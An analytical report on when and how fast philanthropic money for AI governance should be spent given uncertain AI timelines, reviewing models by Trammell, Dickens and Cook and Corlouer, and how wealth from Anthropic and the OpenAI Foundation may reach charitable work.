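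Individuals should therefore consider what they are unusually well placed to do, as well as when they think transformative AI is likely to arrive. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on it arriving very early, and school pupils on it arriving later, even if they all agree on the likely dates. A 17-year-old can do little to prepare for AI arriving in 2027, but could be a senior official by 2046. Ord tells Wiblin that a five-year project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative is still worth choosing, even if the risk of finishing too late halves its expected value. He also warns people not to avoid such projects for fear of feeling foolish if AI overtakes them, since the choice can be right even if the project fails.

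Ord recommends that governments, universities and the rest of society prepare more for early arrival, because they have done so little. He is less sure that specialists need to do more. He uses "hedging" to mean giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. In January 2026, he wrote in a discussion called *Propose a debate topic* that the effective altruism movement's hedge had become "more of a full-on bet". *Timelines to what?* is less critical, and says it is unclear whether the field's present division of effort is far from the weighted shares, which give 13% to decisions after 2036.

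Neither of them has a count of who is working on what, and Delaney suggests that someone make one. Funders could start by asking the organisations they support which projects would still be useful if transformative AI arrived in 2046, and how much they spend on those projects.

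## How fast a philanthropic budget should be spent

Funders who set money aside in case transformative AI arrives late still have to decide when to spend it. Invested money grows, so it can pay for more work later, but it may be too late to help if transformative AI arrives before it is spent. A spending schedule is a plan for what share of a fund to spend each year.

At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million saved in 2026 becomes $2.65 million by 2046. The chance that AGI arrives before then is about one in three, based on rough figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If the money would be useless in that case, the expected amount is $1.77 million, which is still more than the $1 million that could be spent in 2026. Saving would be worse than spending immediately if the chance of AGI arriving before 2046 were above 62%.

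This calculation doesn't account for what the money would buy. A law that loses 5% of its effect each year has 36% left after twenty years, which is another reason to wait. But the law also prevents harm from ordinary AI systems during those years, and waiting gives up that benefit. The work may also become more expensive, and if nobody funds young organisations now, there may be few good ones to fund in 2046.

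### Patient philanthropy

The best-known case for waiting is the economist Philip Trammell's argument for patient philanthropy. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) models two funders of the same public good. One prefers benefits now to equal benefits later, and the other cares less about when they come. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. The patient funder spends nothing at first because the impatient one is already spending more than he thinks wise, so his own money will do more good later. The impatient funder foresees this and spends even faster, knowing that the patient funder will pay for the later years.

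Real donors do differ this much. Trammell cites a survey of the effective altruism community in which 44% of 377 respondents did not prefer benefits merely because they came sooner, while 10% discounted later benefits by at least 5% a year.

Trammell has estimated that a perfectly patient funder should wait about fifty years before spending on a narrow cause if the cause has one other funder, equally rich and as impatient as most people. A fund that began in 2026 would then make its first grants in about 2076. On the panel's rough figures, AGI is more likely than not to have arrived by then, so a funder who wants to influence its arrival can't wait that long.

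Trammell's paper also gives a formula for a funder acting alone:

share of the fund to spend each year = r − (r − δ)/γ

Here r is the return on investments, δ is the rate at which the funder discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls as the year's total rises. At γ = 1, each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, and at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

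A constant yearly chance that the money becomes useless has the same effect in this formula as impatience. A one in three chance that transformative AI arrives within twenty years is about 2% a year. If that is the funder's only reason to discount the future and the return is 5%, she should spend 2% of the fund a year at γ = 1 and 3.5% at γ = 2. Ord's median arrival date of 2038 implies a risk of nearly 6% a year, and the formula gives a spending rate between 5% and 6% for either value of γ. With no risk and no impatience, there is no best plan at γ = 1, because waiting a little longer is always better.

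The formula assumes that each year's spending produces its benefits in that year. That assumption fits malaria nets better than preparations for transformative AI, which build up over many years and are then needed all at once.

Trammell sits on the management committee of a fund that puts the idea into practice. Inside Philanthropy (2021) describes the fund as having $1 million from donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and a goal of $100 million. Trammell expected it to do the most good when there was "either a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". He doubted that COVID-19 was such a moment, because most of its damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were happy to fund the response to that kind of crisis. Urgent AI work also has large funders now, so a patient donor could leave it to them and save for the years after public interest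 in AI has faded, when a small regulator or research institute might lose its other support.

Saving has its own risks. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* mentions that humanity may destroy itself before the money is spent, or that future people may be too rich to need it. The law could also change to force funders to spend sooner. In 2021 two American senators proposed minimum payouts for donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for charity and decide later where it goes. Trammell calculates that for a very patient funder who supplies only a small part of a cause's money, a minimum payout is almost as bad as losing the whole fund.

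Bouchard (2025) points out in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that if a donor gave $10 billion to poor people today, the recipients could invest it themselves at 7% a year. If they would rather spend it, a donor who saves it for a century is overriding their choice. The nearest equivalent in AI governance is to give an institute an endowment and let its staff decide when to spend it. This would protect the money if the donor lost interest, but the staff might spend it too quickly or hoard it to keep their jobs.

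### A toy model with an arrival date

Michael Dickens, who writes about when donors should give, added an uncertain arrival date to the problem. An adapted version of his model produced the advice, discussed earlier, to do nothing but capacity building until 2050. In the original, donors start with a fixed sum, and once a decade they decide how much to spend on AI safety research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they haven't funded enough research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend whatever money is left on other good things, and each doubling of that money adds the same amount of value.

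If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. If the median is a hundred years away, it is best to spend nothing for the first fifty years and about 1% a year after that. If it is ten years away, it is best to spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards. In every case, spending falls once the median date has passed without AGI.

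These rates are low partly because Dickens gave value to the money left after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft that money had no value, and the best plan spent much more, in some cases the whole fund in one decade. Donors who think money will be useless after AGI arrives should therefore spend faster than 3%. In the model, donors can also turn any sum into research immediately. Training researchers or officials actually takes years, so spending would have to begin before the model's peak. Dickens thought it more likely than not that donors focused on the long term were spending too slowly.

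### Research and influence

A more detailed model treats research and political influence separately, which matters for governance work. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants AGI to go well. The funder has three stocks that change over time: money (M), research (R) and influence (I). Research includes knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. Influence covers everything from personal contacts in AI companies to laws. With the model's main guesses filled in, the yearly changes in the three stocks are

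M′ = r × M − a − b

R′ = a^0.3 − 0.03 × R

I′ = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The funder chooses a and b, the yearly spending on research and on influence. Money grows at a rate r that starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 mean that doubling spending produces only 23% more new research or 15% more new influence. The term I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for people who already have some. The last term in each of the lower two lines represents decay, since research becomes outdated and contacts lose their positions. The variable c is how much influence a given sum buys compared with 2015, and it falls as more people compete for the attention of AI developers.

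Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. Preparedness (S) is

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

so that plenty of one can partly, but not fully, make up for a lack of the other. If AGI arrives at a given time, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (S − h)))

where e is about 2.718, h is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and k sets how steeply the chance rises around that level. A graph of Q looks like a stretched S, almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. An improvement in preparedness that raises the chance of success from 27% to 50% would raise it only from 1.8% to 4.7% if preparedness were much lower to begin with. The same work is then worth about eight times as much in the middle of the curve as near the bottom.

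The funder looks for the schedule that maximises

U = the integral over all arrival times t of Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t)

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and the last factor applies a discount of about 2% a year for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless. This is close to the accounting at the start of the report, except that it leaves out B, the good done before arrival.

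Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. The levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The table gives the share of the fund to spend in an average year between 2022 and 2030, and how much better the best schedule does than spending 4% every year.

| Difficulty | Spend: 2030 median | 2040 | 2050 | Gain: 2030 median | 2040 | 2050 |
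|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% | 37.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% | 39.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% | 12.3% | 5.85% | 1.55% |

The gains are relative. If spending 4% a year gave a 30% chance of success, a gain of 12% would raise it to 33.6%.

If the median forecast for transformative AI is 2050, the best spending rates are 5–15% a year, well above the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending. But the gains from switching to those rates are small, especially if the problem is hard. A funder who spends 4% a year instead loses much less if they expect AI to arrive late than if they expect it soon.

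In the table, a harder problem calls for slower spending if AGI is far off and faster spending if AGI is expected by 2030. When AGI is far off, a funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat bottom of the curve and does best to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but there is no time to do this if AGI is expected by 2030.

Some of the published figures disagree. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, the text gives average spending as 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places. For a hard problem and a 2040 median, it gives both 8% and 6%. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the gain over spending 4% a year is 14.9% in the table but "around 30%" in the discussion. The steepness of the medium curve is 0.10 in a footnote and 0.15 in the appendix. The equation for influence also subtracts a negative decay rate, which would make influence grow, though the half-life in the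 text shows that it should shrink. These slips don't change the general pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points.

### When to pay for influence

Under this model's assumptions, influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, which is a reason to delay spending. But the price of influence also rises, and can eventually reach fifty times its 2015 level, so there is also a reason to spend early.

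Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, and a funder can spend $1 million on influence in 2026 or invest it at 8.5% and spend it in 2038. By 2038 the money has grown 2.66-fold. With an exponent of 0.2, that buys 1.22 times as much influence if prices haven't changed. Influence from 2026 has fourteen years to decay and only 3% of it is left in 2040, while influence from 2038 has two years to decay and 61% is left. Altogether the later purchase is worth about 24 times as much, so it is better unless the price rises more than 24-fold in the meantime. (This ignores the advantage that existing influence gives in acquiring more.)

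The price of influence probably can't rise that much within the model. A given sum bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015. If that share kept falling as fast as it did from 2017 to 2022, it would be 36% in 2026. A further fall to the model's floor of 2% would raise the price 18-fold.

This result depends mostly on how fast the effect fades, and the model uses the same rate for everything from a lunch with a company executive to a statute. The table repeats the calculation with the rates suggested earlier for different measures.

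| Yearly loss | Kind of effect | Price rise needed to make 2026 the better year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | State policies decided in close referendums | 1.4-fold |
| 5% | A statute with a regulator and a budget | 2.3-fold |
| 20% | An executive order or a company promise | 18-fold |
| 22% | Influence in Cook and Corlouer's model | 24-fold |

A statute could easily become 2.3 times as hard to pass over twelve years, as AI companies grow richer and hire more lobbyists. Donors who expect a long wait should therefore fund work on durable laws early and delay paying for access to particular companies or ministers. The ratios would be the same if AGI arrived in 2050 instead of 2040, provided the funder still chose between spending in 2026 and 2038.

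But these results depend on knowing that AGI won't arrive before 2038. If it were equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, money held back until 2038 would be useless half the time. A price rise of only 1.9-fold would then be enough to make 2026 the better year to buy influence that fades at the model's rate. A statute whose influence fades by 5% a year would be worth paying for in 2026 even if the price never rose.

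In this model, a funder gains much more influence by spreading spending over many years than by spending everything in one, because with an exponent of 0.2, a tenth of the money buys 63% as much influence as the full amount. Returns may diminish this steeply for keeping up contacts with officials. That is less plausible for passing a law, since a campaign with a tenth of the budget it needs may achieve nothing.

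### How far to trust the model

The model has about forty inputs, and most of them are guesses. Tristan Cook, who supplied the estimates, wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His 90% interval for the decay of influence runs from a half-life of about twelve weeks to one of 4.6 years. Even with a half-life of 4.6 years, the price of influence would have to rise more than sevenfold before buying it in 2026 was better than buying it in 2038. His interval for the eventual price of influence runs from ten to a thousand times the 2015 level.

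One important input, the effective altruism movement's wealth, was out of date within weeks. Cook and Corlouer estimated it at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They assumed that about $4 billion of the total would go to AI risk. They published on 24 October 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

His fortune also accounted for most of the growth in the movement's money, which they estimate at 21% a year since 2015. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives 6–7% a year. In the model, a smaller fund and slower growth each lower the best spending rate, so the collapse weakened the case for spending much faster.

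The schedule may not be a funder's most important decision. When Cook and Corlouer halved the starting money, the model's measure of success fell by 31%, from 0.317 to 0.219. That is about twice the 14.9% a funder gains by switching from spending 4% a year to the best schedule, in the case of medium difficulty and a 2040 median. If over half the money is in one fortune, the best schedule would not make up for losing it.

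In late November, Cook added a simulation that treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain. In it, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% of the fund a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are all far below 35%. The simulation used few samples, but it is a better guide than any one cell of the table for someone who is unsure of the inputs.

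Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, particularly for long timelines, is that it leaves out outside research. Universities, governments and companies will do a lot of work on AI safety before 2050, whatever one group of donors does. If they do most of what is needed, the donors' schedule hardly matters. If they neglect particular problems, such as keeping a small regulator independent, donors should save for those problems rather than for the whole field.

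The assumption of a single funder is also doubtful. Trammell, commenting on the model, preferred to treat the problem as a game, because other funders and AI developers may change their plans in response to the funder's. Cook thought the simplification reasonable for AI risk, since the main funders share a goal. This view was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now, when many people are becoming rich from AI and may give independently.

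Finally, in the model, more spending always helps a little. Readers doubted this because the number of good projects may be limited, and a movement that spends extravagantly can get a bad reputation. Governance work seems especially exposed to the reputational problem, because a sudden surge of spending on lobbying for AI rules would give opponents an easy argument against them.

### When the forecast changes

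The best spending rate depends on the timeline, so a funder might want to revise the schedule with every new forecast. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated the gain from doing so using two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who had been nearly certain of the later forecast and became nearly certain of the earlier one would gain 35–40% by switching to the right schedule (35% in the worked example, 40% in the summary). A funder who changed her mind in the other direction would gain about 20%.

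A smaller change, such as moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast, brought very little gain. The AI Futures Project's medians moved several times during 2026, and a funder who already held a broad distribution could have left her budget almost unchanged each time. People who are nearly certain about timelines have the most to gain from thinking harder about them. In Cook's results, the largest gains came when the problem was hard and a funder was confident of an early arrival but wrong, because she would have spent money that could have grown for decades.

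Dickens (2026) describes a much simpler method, designed for his own giving, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. If he knew when transformative AI would arrive, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can build on one another and later gifts benefit from better information. Since he doesn't know, he divides his money between the possible dates in proportion to their probability. If arrival in five years and arrival in ten years were equally likely, he would spread half the money over five years and half over ten. He would then give 15% of the original sum each year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a median arrival date seven years away, he calculates that he should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

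The table applies the method to a longer timeline. It uses the invented distribution from the discussion of persistence, which gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving in 4 years, 40% in 14 years and 35% in 34 years. Dickens leaves out investment returns, so the last column adds a return of 5% a year after inflation.

| Years from now | Yearly giving, no returns | Yearly giving, 5% returns |
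|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10.1% of the original sum | 13.3% |
| 5–14 | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| 15–34 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

This donor thinks transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within four years, but she still gives about 40% of her money in that time if the money earns no return. She still has money to give in the 2050s. Investment returns matter more the longer she waits, and they more than double what she can give in the last twenty years. Readers of the post disagreed about how high a return to expect from AI investments, which is partly a question of what the fund should own.

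Dickens recommends repeating the calculation before each gift, since every year without transformative AI changes the probabilities. His rule of spending equal amounts each year is a compromise between competing reasons he didn't try to measure, and it doesn't distinguish between a durable law and a short-lived campaign. But the rule keeps some money for both early and late arrival, and it needs only a timeline, whereas Cook and Corlouer's model needs about forty inputs.

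### Keeping money for the arrival itself

The models so far mostly treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline. Cook and Corlouer also tried a version in which the funder gets a warning shortly before AGI. Spending 10% of the money during a six-month warning raised the measure of success by 36%, and spending 20% during a one-year warning raised it by 56%. Surprisingly, the best plan with a warning also involved spending more beforehand, perhaps because the final effort is worth more when earlier work has already reached the steep part of the curve.

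In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation with Tom Davidson, William MacAskill argues that large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If AI can do the work of staff that new charities now have to find and train, a donor could fund a huge amount of research within months, for example on defences against biological weapons. Davidson and MacAskill also expect high investment returns before then. They acknowledge that new donors may crowd out the old ones, and that donors' values may change while they wait. MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real-world experience, which more AI labour can't speed up.

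Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested giving about 5% of a large donor's present budget before the end of 2029. She and her colleagues would give 30–50%. These shares work out to roughly 1.5% and 9–15% a year over the time that remained when she wrote. She argues that organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and that donors need practice before they can give away large sums well. Another critic thinks that by the time of an intelligence explosion, either it will be too late for money to make much difference or there will be so much money that more is hardly needed.

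If transformative AI is decades away, a donor who keeps nearly everything for the explosion takes a greater risk. If there is a 2% chance each year that the fund's managers lose interest in its purpose, the chance that they stay committed for twenty years is only 67%. MacAskill and Davidson suggest giving irrevocable control to an independent foundation with a written constitution. That would reduce the danger, but a constitution written in 2026 could be wrong about what the money should buy in 2046. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can put all their money into good projects that already exist.

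A long wait strengthens Carol N's point about organisations, and MacAskill partly agrees with that point. He says the best use of money now is often to enable larger and more effective giving later. An institute that starts in 2027 on $1 million a year would have nineteen years of results by 2046. A donor deciding where to put $100 million that year could judge the institute by its record, and its staff would already know the officials they had to work with.

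## How money made from AI could reach later charitable work

Much of the money for AI governance in 2046 could come from shares in today's AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the wealth implied by leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended charitable giving. An Associated Press report carried by KSL describes her estimate as napkin math. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, so an extra $37 billion would be an increase of about 6%.

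So far, most of this money is in shares that people and companies have promised to use for good causes. The largest promises come from Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, and from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

### What Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The company has given 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund's holding is worth about $80 billion at about $95 a share, a price the stock reached soon after the listing. These figures come from TechCrunch, as relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The board can, but doesn't have to, add another 2% of the company's shares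 each time Anthropic's value rises by half, which would first happen at $124.50 a share.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it can pay groups of people directly as well as give to charities. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it had not said how it would govern the fund, who could receive money or when payments would start, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. Anthropic had already promised $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers before it announced the fund, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026), although TechCrunch describes that money as the fund's first commitment.

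About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have pledged shares to charities of their choice. The company matches longer-serving employees' gifts three to one and newer employees' gifts one to one. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add about $53 billion. The employees' pledges average nearly $9 million per participant, although the earliest staff probably account for much of the total.

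Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Eighty per cent of those shares is worth about $129 billion at $95 a share, or $113 billion at the offer price, which is close to the Associated Press's figure of $112 billion.

TechCrunch's total of $156 billion covers the fund, the staff pledges and the matching, but not the founders' pledge. Adding it could count some shares twice, because the founders may have promised part of their equity through the matching programme. Anthropic's own total is safer to use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* gives it as roughly 20% of the company's shares for all these commitments combined. That would be about 3.4 billion shares, worth about $320 billion at $95 each.

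### From a pledged share to a grant

Employees first have to earn their shares by staying at the company for a set time, which is called vesting. Someone who leaves early usually loses any unvested shares, so a charity counting on those shares would not receive them.

The next stage is the lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, Mint reports. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. The largest single release in the prospectus, of up to 3 billion shares, comes no later than 180 days after the prospectus, which would be in mid-May. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up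 Expiry* sets out the schedule and repeats the prospectus's warning that such releases could push the price down. A charity expecting a certain number of shares therefore doesn't know what they will be worth when it receives them.

Before the listing, Anthropic arranged for outside investors to buy up to $6 billion of shares from some current and former staff, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. Anyone who sold then could have donated the money immediately, but the shares were sold at a company valuation of about $350 billion, less than a quarter of its valuation at the listing.

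When donors are free to act, they can sell their shares and give away the cash, or give the shares themselves. Selling usually means paying capital gains tax, which can exceed a third of the gain for a rich Californian. Giving shares to a charity usually avoids that tax, so most large donors will probably use a foundation or a donor-advised fund.

The longest delay can occur after shares enter a donor-advised fund. Donors get their tax deduction at that point, but no federal law sets a deadline for the fund to pass the money on. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. A company like Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no such minimum. Billions of dollars could therefore count as donated for years before any institute receives a grant.

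How the money reaches charity also affects what it can fund. Anthropic says it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, and American law restricts lobbying with money from foundations and donor-advised funds. These limits will make it easier to fund research, training for officials or monitoring of an existing law than a campaign to pass a new one. A donor who wants to fund such a campaign may have to sell shares, pay the tax and give without a deduction.

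A donor can also change their mind at any point before the transfer. If an employee entitled to three-for-one matching fails to give $1 million, charities lose $4 million. The matching gives employees a strong incentive to keep their pledges, but the founders' pledge depends more on their continued goodwill. The prospectus still listed their shares as their own on 30 September, so the pledge was then a revocable promise. The pledge also doesn't require the founders to give to AI causes. According to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

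### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake in OpenAI, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to honour a pledge. At the end of 2025 the stake was worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, and a 5% payout would have been about 200 times as much.

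The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation received its stake only in October, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. Before the deal, Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation and OpenAI's board, described the stake as a way for the Foundation to give more. His *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) also announced a $50 million programme for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. That programme accounted for nearly all of the 2025 grants, with $40.5 million going to 208 nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

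In March 2026 the Foundation promised $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By early December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. A foundation can evidently go from tens of millions to a billion in commitments within about a year. But $1 billion is only 0.6% of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

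In October 2025 the Foundation had also promised $25 billion for similar causes, without saying when it would spend the money. The $1 billion is best treated as part of that sum. At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years, so the Foundation could still be making these grants in 2050. The rest of its holdings may never become grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP, points out that a charity in this position can also pursue its mission through its company's product.

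### How much is meant for AI governance

Neither organisation has published a budget for AI governance. Health and "AI resilience" are major priorities for the OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2026, according to Observer. Jacob Trefethen, formerly of Coefficient Giving, leads the health work. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience programme, which covers model safety, the protection of young users and preparation for biological threats. Some of this could support governance work, but the Foundation has said little about laws or public institutions. Its board makes the decisions, advised by a commission. In 2024 the Foundation gave $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded and $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley.

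Anthropic's founders and employees choose which causes they give to, and the company controls the Public Benefit Fund. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare, and AI safety research is often technical rather than about governance. So the share that goes to governance work could be from almost nothing to a quarter or more.

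Current spending on governance is also uncertain. Doubling the 2023 estimate of $18.4 million every year gives about $150 million for 2026. If the field's roughly 500 non-technical staff in 2025 each cost $200,000, an invented figure, the total would be $100 million. Other projects overlap with the field. Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort*, 2025). That is $100 million a year, but the programme also covers education, the humanities and labour.

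The next table shows how much each holding would pay out per year at a rate of 5%, which is close to the best constant rate in Cook's simulation. The figures are based on an Anthropic share price of $95 and the end-of-2025 valuation for the OpenAI Foundation.

| Holding | Value | 5% payout | Value after a 70% fall | 5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80bn | $4.0bn | $24bn | $1.2bn |
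| Anthropic employees' pledges and matching | $76bn | $3.8bn | $23bn | $1.1bn |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | $129bn | $6.5bn | $39bn | $1.9bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn | $8.4bn | $50bn | $2.5bn |

The rows for Anthropic's employees and founders may overlap, so they shouldn't be added. Using Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20% of its shares avoids double counting and gives about $490 billion for Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation together. They would have to pay out about 7.5% of that total each year to supply Ransohoff's $37 billion on their own, though her estimate also covers other companies.

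If a tenth of the Public Benefit Fund's payout went to governance, the field would gain $400 million a year, more than twice its estimated 2026 funding of $150 million. After a 70% fall in the share price, it would still gain $120 million. The employees' pledges and matching, worth $76 billion today, could matter even if much of that money never arrives. If employees honored 80% of their pledges, the share price halved, and their foundations and donor-advised funds paid out 5% a year, with a tenth going to governance, the field would gain about $150 million a year, roughly doubling its funding.

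### How quickly earlier fortunes were given away

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Microsoft went public in 1986, and Bill Gates and his wife set up the Gates Foundation in its present form in 2000. The foundation spent about $100 billion in its first 25 years. In 2025 Gates said it would spend another $200 billion and close at the end of 2045, nearly sixty years after Microsoft went public. If Anthropic's founders took as long to give their money away, they would finish in about 2085.

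Public pledges haven't reliably made donors give faster. Since 2010, billionaires who join the Giving Pledge have promised to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a 2025 study by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of concentrated wealth, examined the Americans who joined in the first year. It found that only one living couple had fulfilled the pledge, along with eight of the 22 signatories who had died. The living still have time, and rising share prices can make donors richer even while they give billions. But a pledge to give eventually is little help in predicting when charities will receive the money.

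Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were quicker to give. Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded, went public in 2012, and the organisation that became Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. They started working out how to give before most of the money was available and hired professional staff to do it.

There are also reasons to expect Anthropic's employees to give quickly. Soskis thinks the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider of donor-advised funds, says people working in AI are already giving, though his company benefits when they open accounts. The matching programme also gives employees an incentive to commit shares, and earlier technology workers seldom had such an incentive.

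If transformative AI is decades away, giving slowly has some advantages, since money that donors haven't spent by 2040 can pay for work in 2046. But donors who see AI as urgent now may feel differently after ten uneventful years. They could keep every promise to give to charity and still move their money from AI governance to malaria or cancer. Funding for work in the 2040s therefore depends more on whether donors stay interested in AI than on whether they give everything away by 2035.

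### Whether the field can use the money

A field's absorptive capacity is how much it can spend in a year before extra money achieves much less. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects as president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Even giving cash to poor people has bottlenecks. The charity GiveDirectly sends money through mobile phones, and some recipients need a phone, which costs about $15. To prepare for a rise in donations, GiveDirectly has raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones.

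AI governance is harder to expand because it needs people who understand both the technology and how governments work. At a hypothetical cost of $200,000 a person, the Public Benefit Fund's $4 billion payout would pay for 20,000 staff. A field of 500 growing 30% a year would take 14 years to reach that size. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, nobody could usefully spend that much on governance staff in time. If it arrives in 2050, the field could grow large enough to use that budget, provided recruitment keeps up and there is enough useful work for so many people.

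More money can also raise prices without producing more work. If ten donors compete for the same experienced policy researcher, her salary rises but she doesn't work more hours. Donors can avoid some of this by paying for training, or by endowing organisations that will grow slowly. A $20 million endowment that pays out 5% a year gives an institute $1 million annually. Donors could endow fifty such institutes for $1 billion, but they would still have to find fifty good groups of founders.

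Other causes can use large sums sooner, and established funders are already adjusting. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expects much more funding for this kind of work. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot to spend faster, but that there was plenty of room for other organisations. If governance groups can't show donors how they would use more money, much of the AI wealth will probably go to causes that can.

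### Funders with a stake in the companies

The people giving this money would often profit if governments regulated AI companies less. If a testing law made Anthropic worth 1% less, the Public Benefit Fund would lose about $800 million, or a fifth of a year's payout at 5%. The fund's managers might support the law anyway, but an institute that depended on them could reasonably wonder whether campaigning for it would put its funding at risk.

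New America, a think tank in Washington, had received millions of dollars from Google and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. In 2017, it parted with its Open Markets group after the group's director publicly praised a European fine against Google. New America denied that Google had influenced the decision. The group became an independent institute and continued criticising large technology companies, but it needed other donors. Self-censorship is harder to detect, because nobody outside an institute sees a report that its staff decided not to write.

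Funders can also influence a field by choosing which projects to support. Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, an AI policy advocacy group, and supports tighter export controls on chips and measures against rivals who copy its models through distillation. There are security arguments for both policies, but both would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. A company is less likely to pay for a campaign to make it liable for more of the damage its models cause. Some of Anthropic's grants may also bring in customers. Under its Claude Corps programme, at least 400 nonprofits will receive $10,000 each and free Claude credits, according to Fortune (2026).

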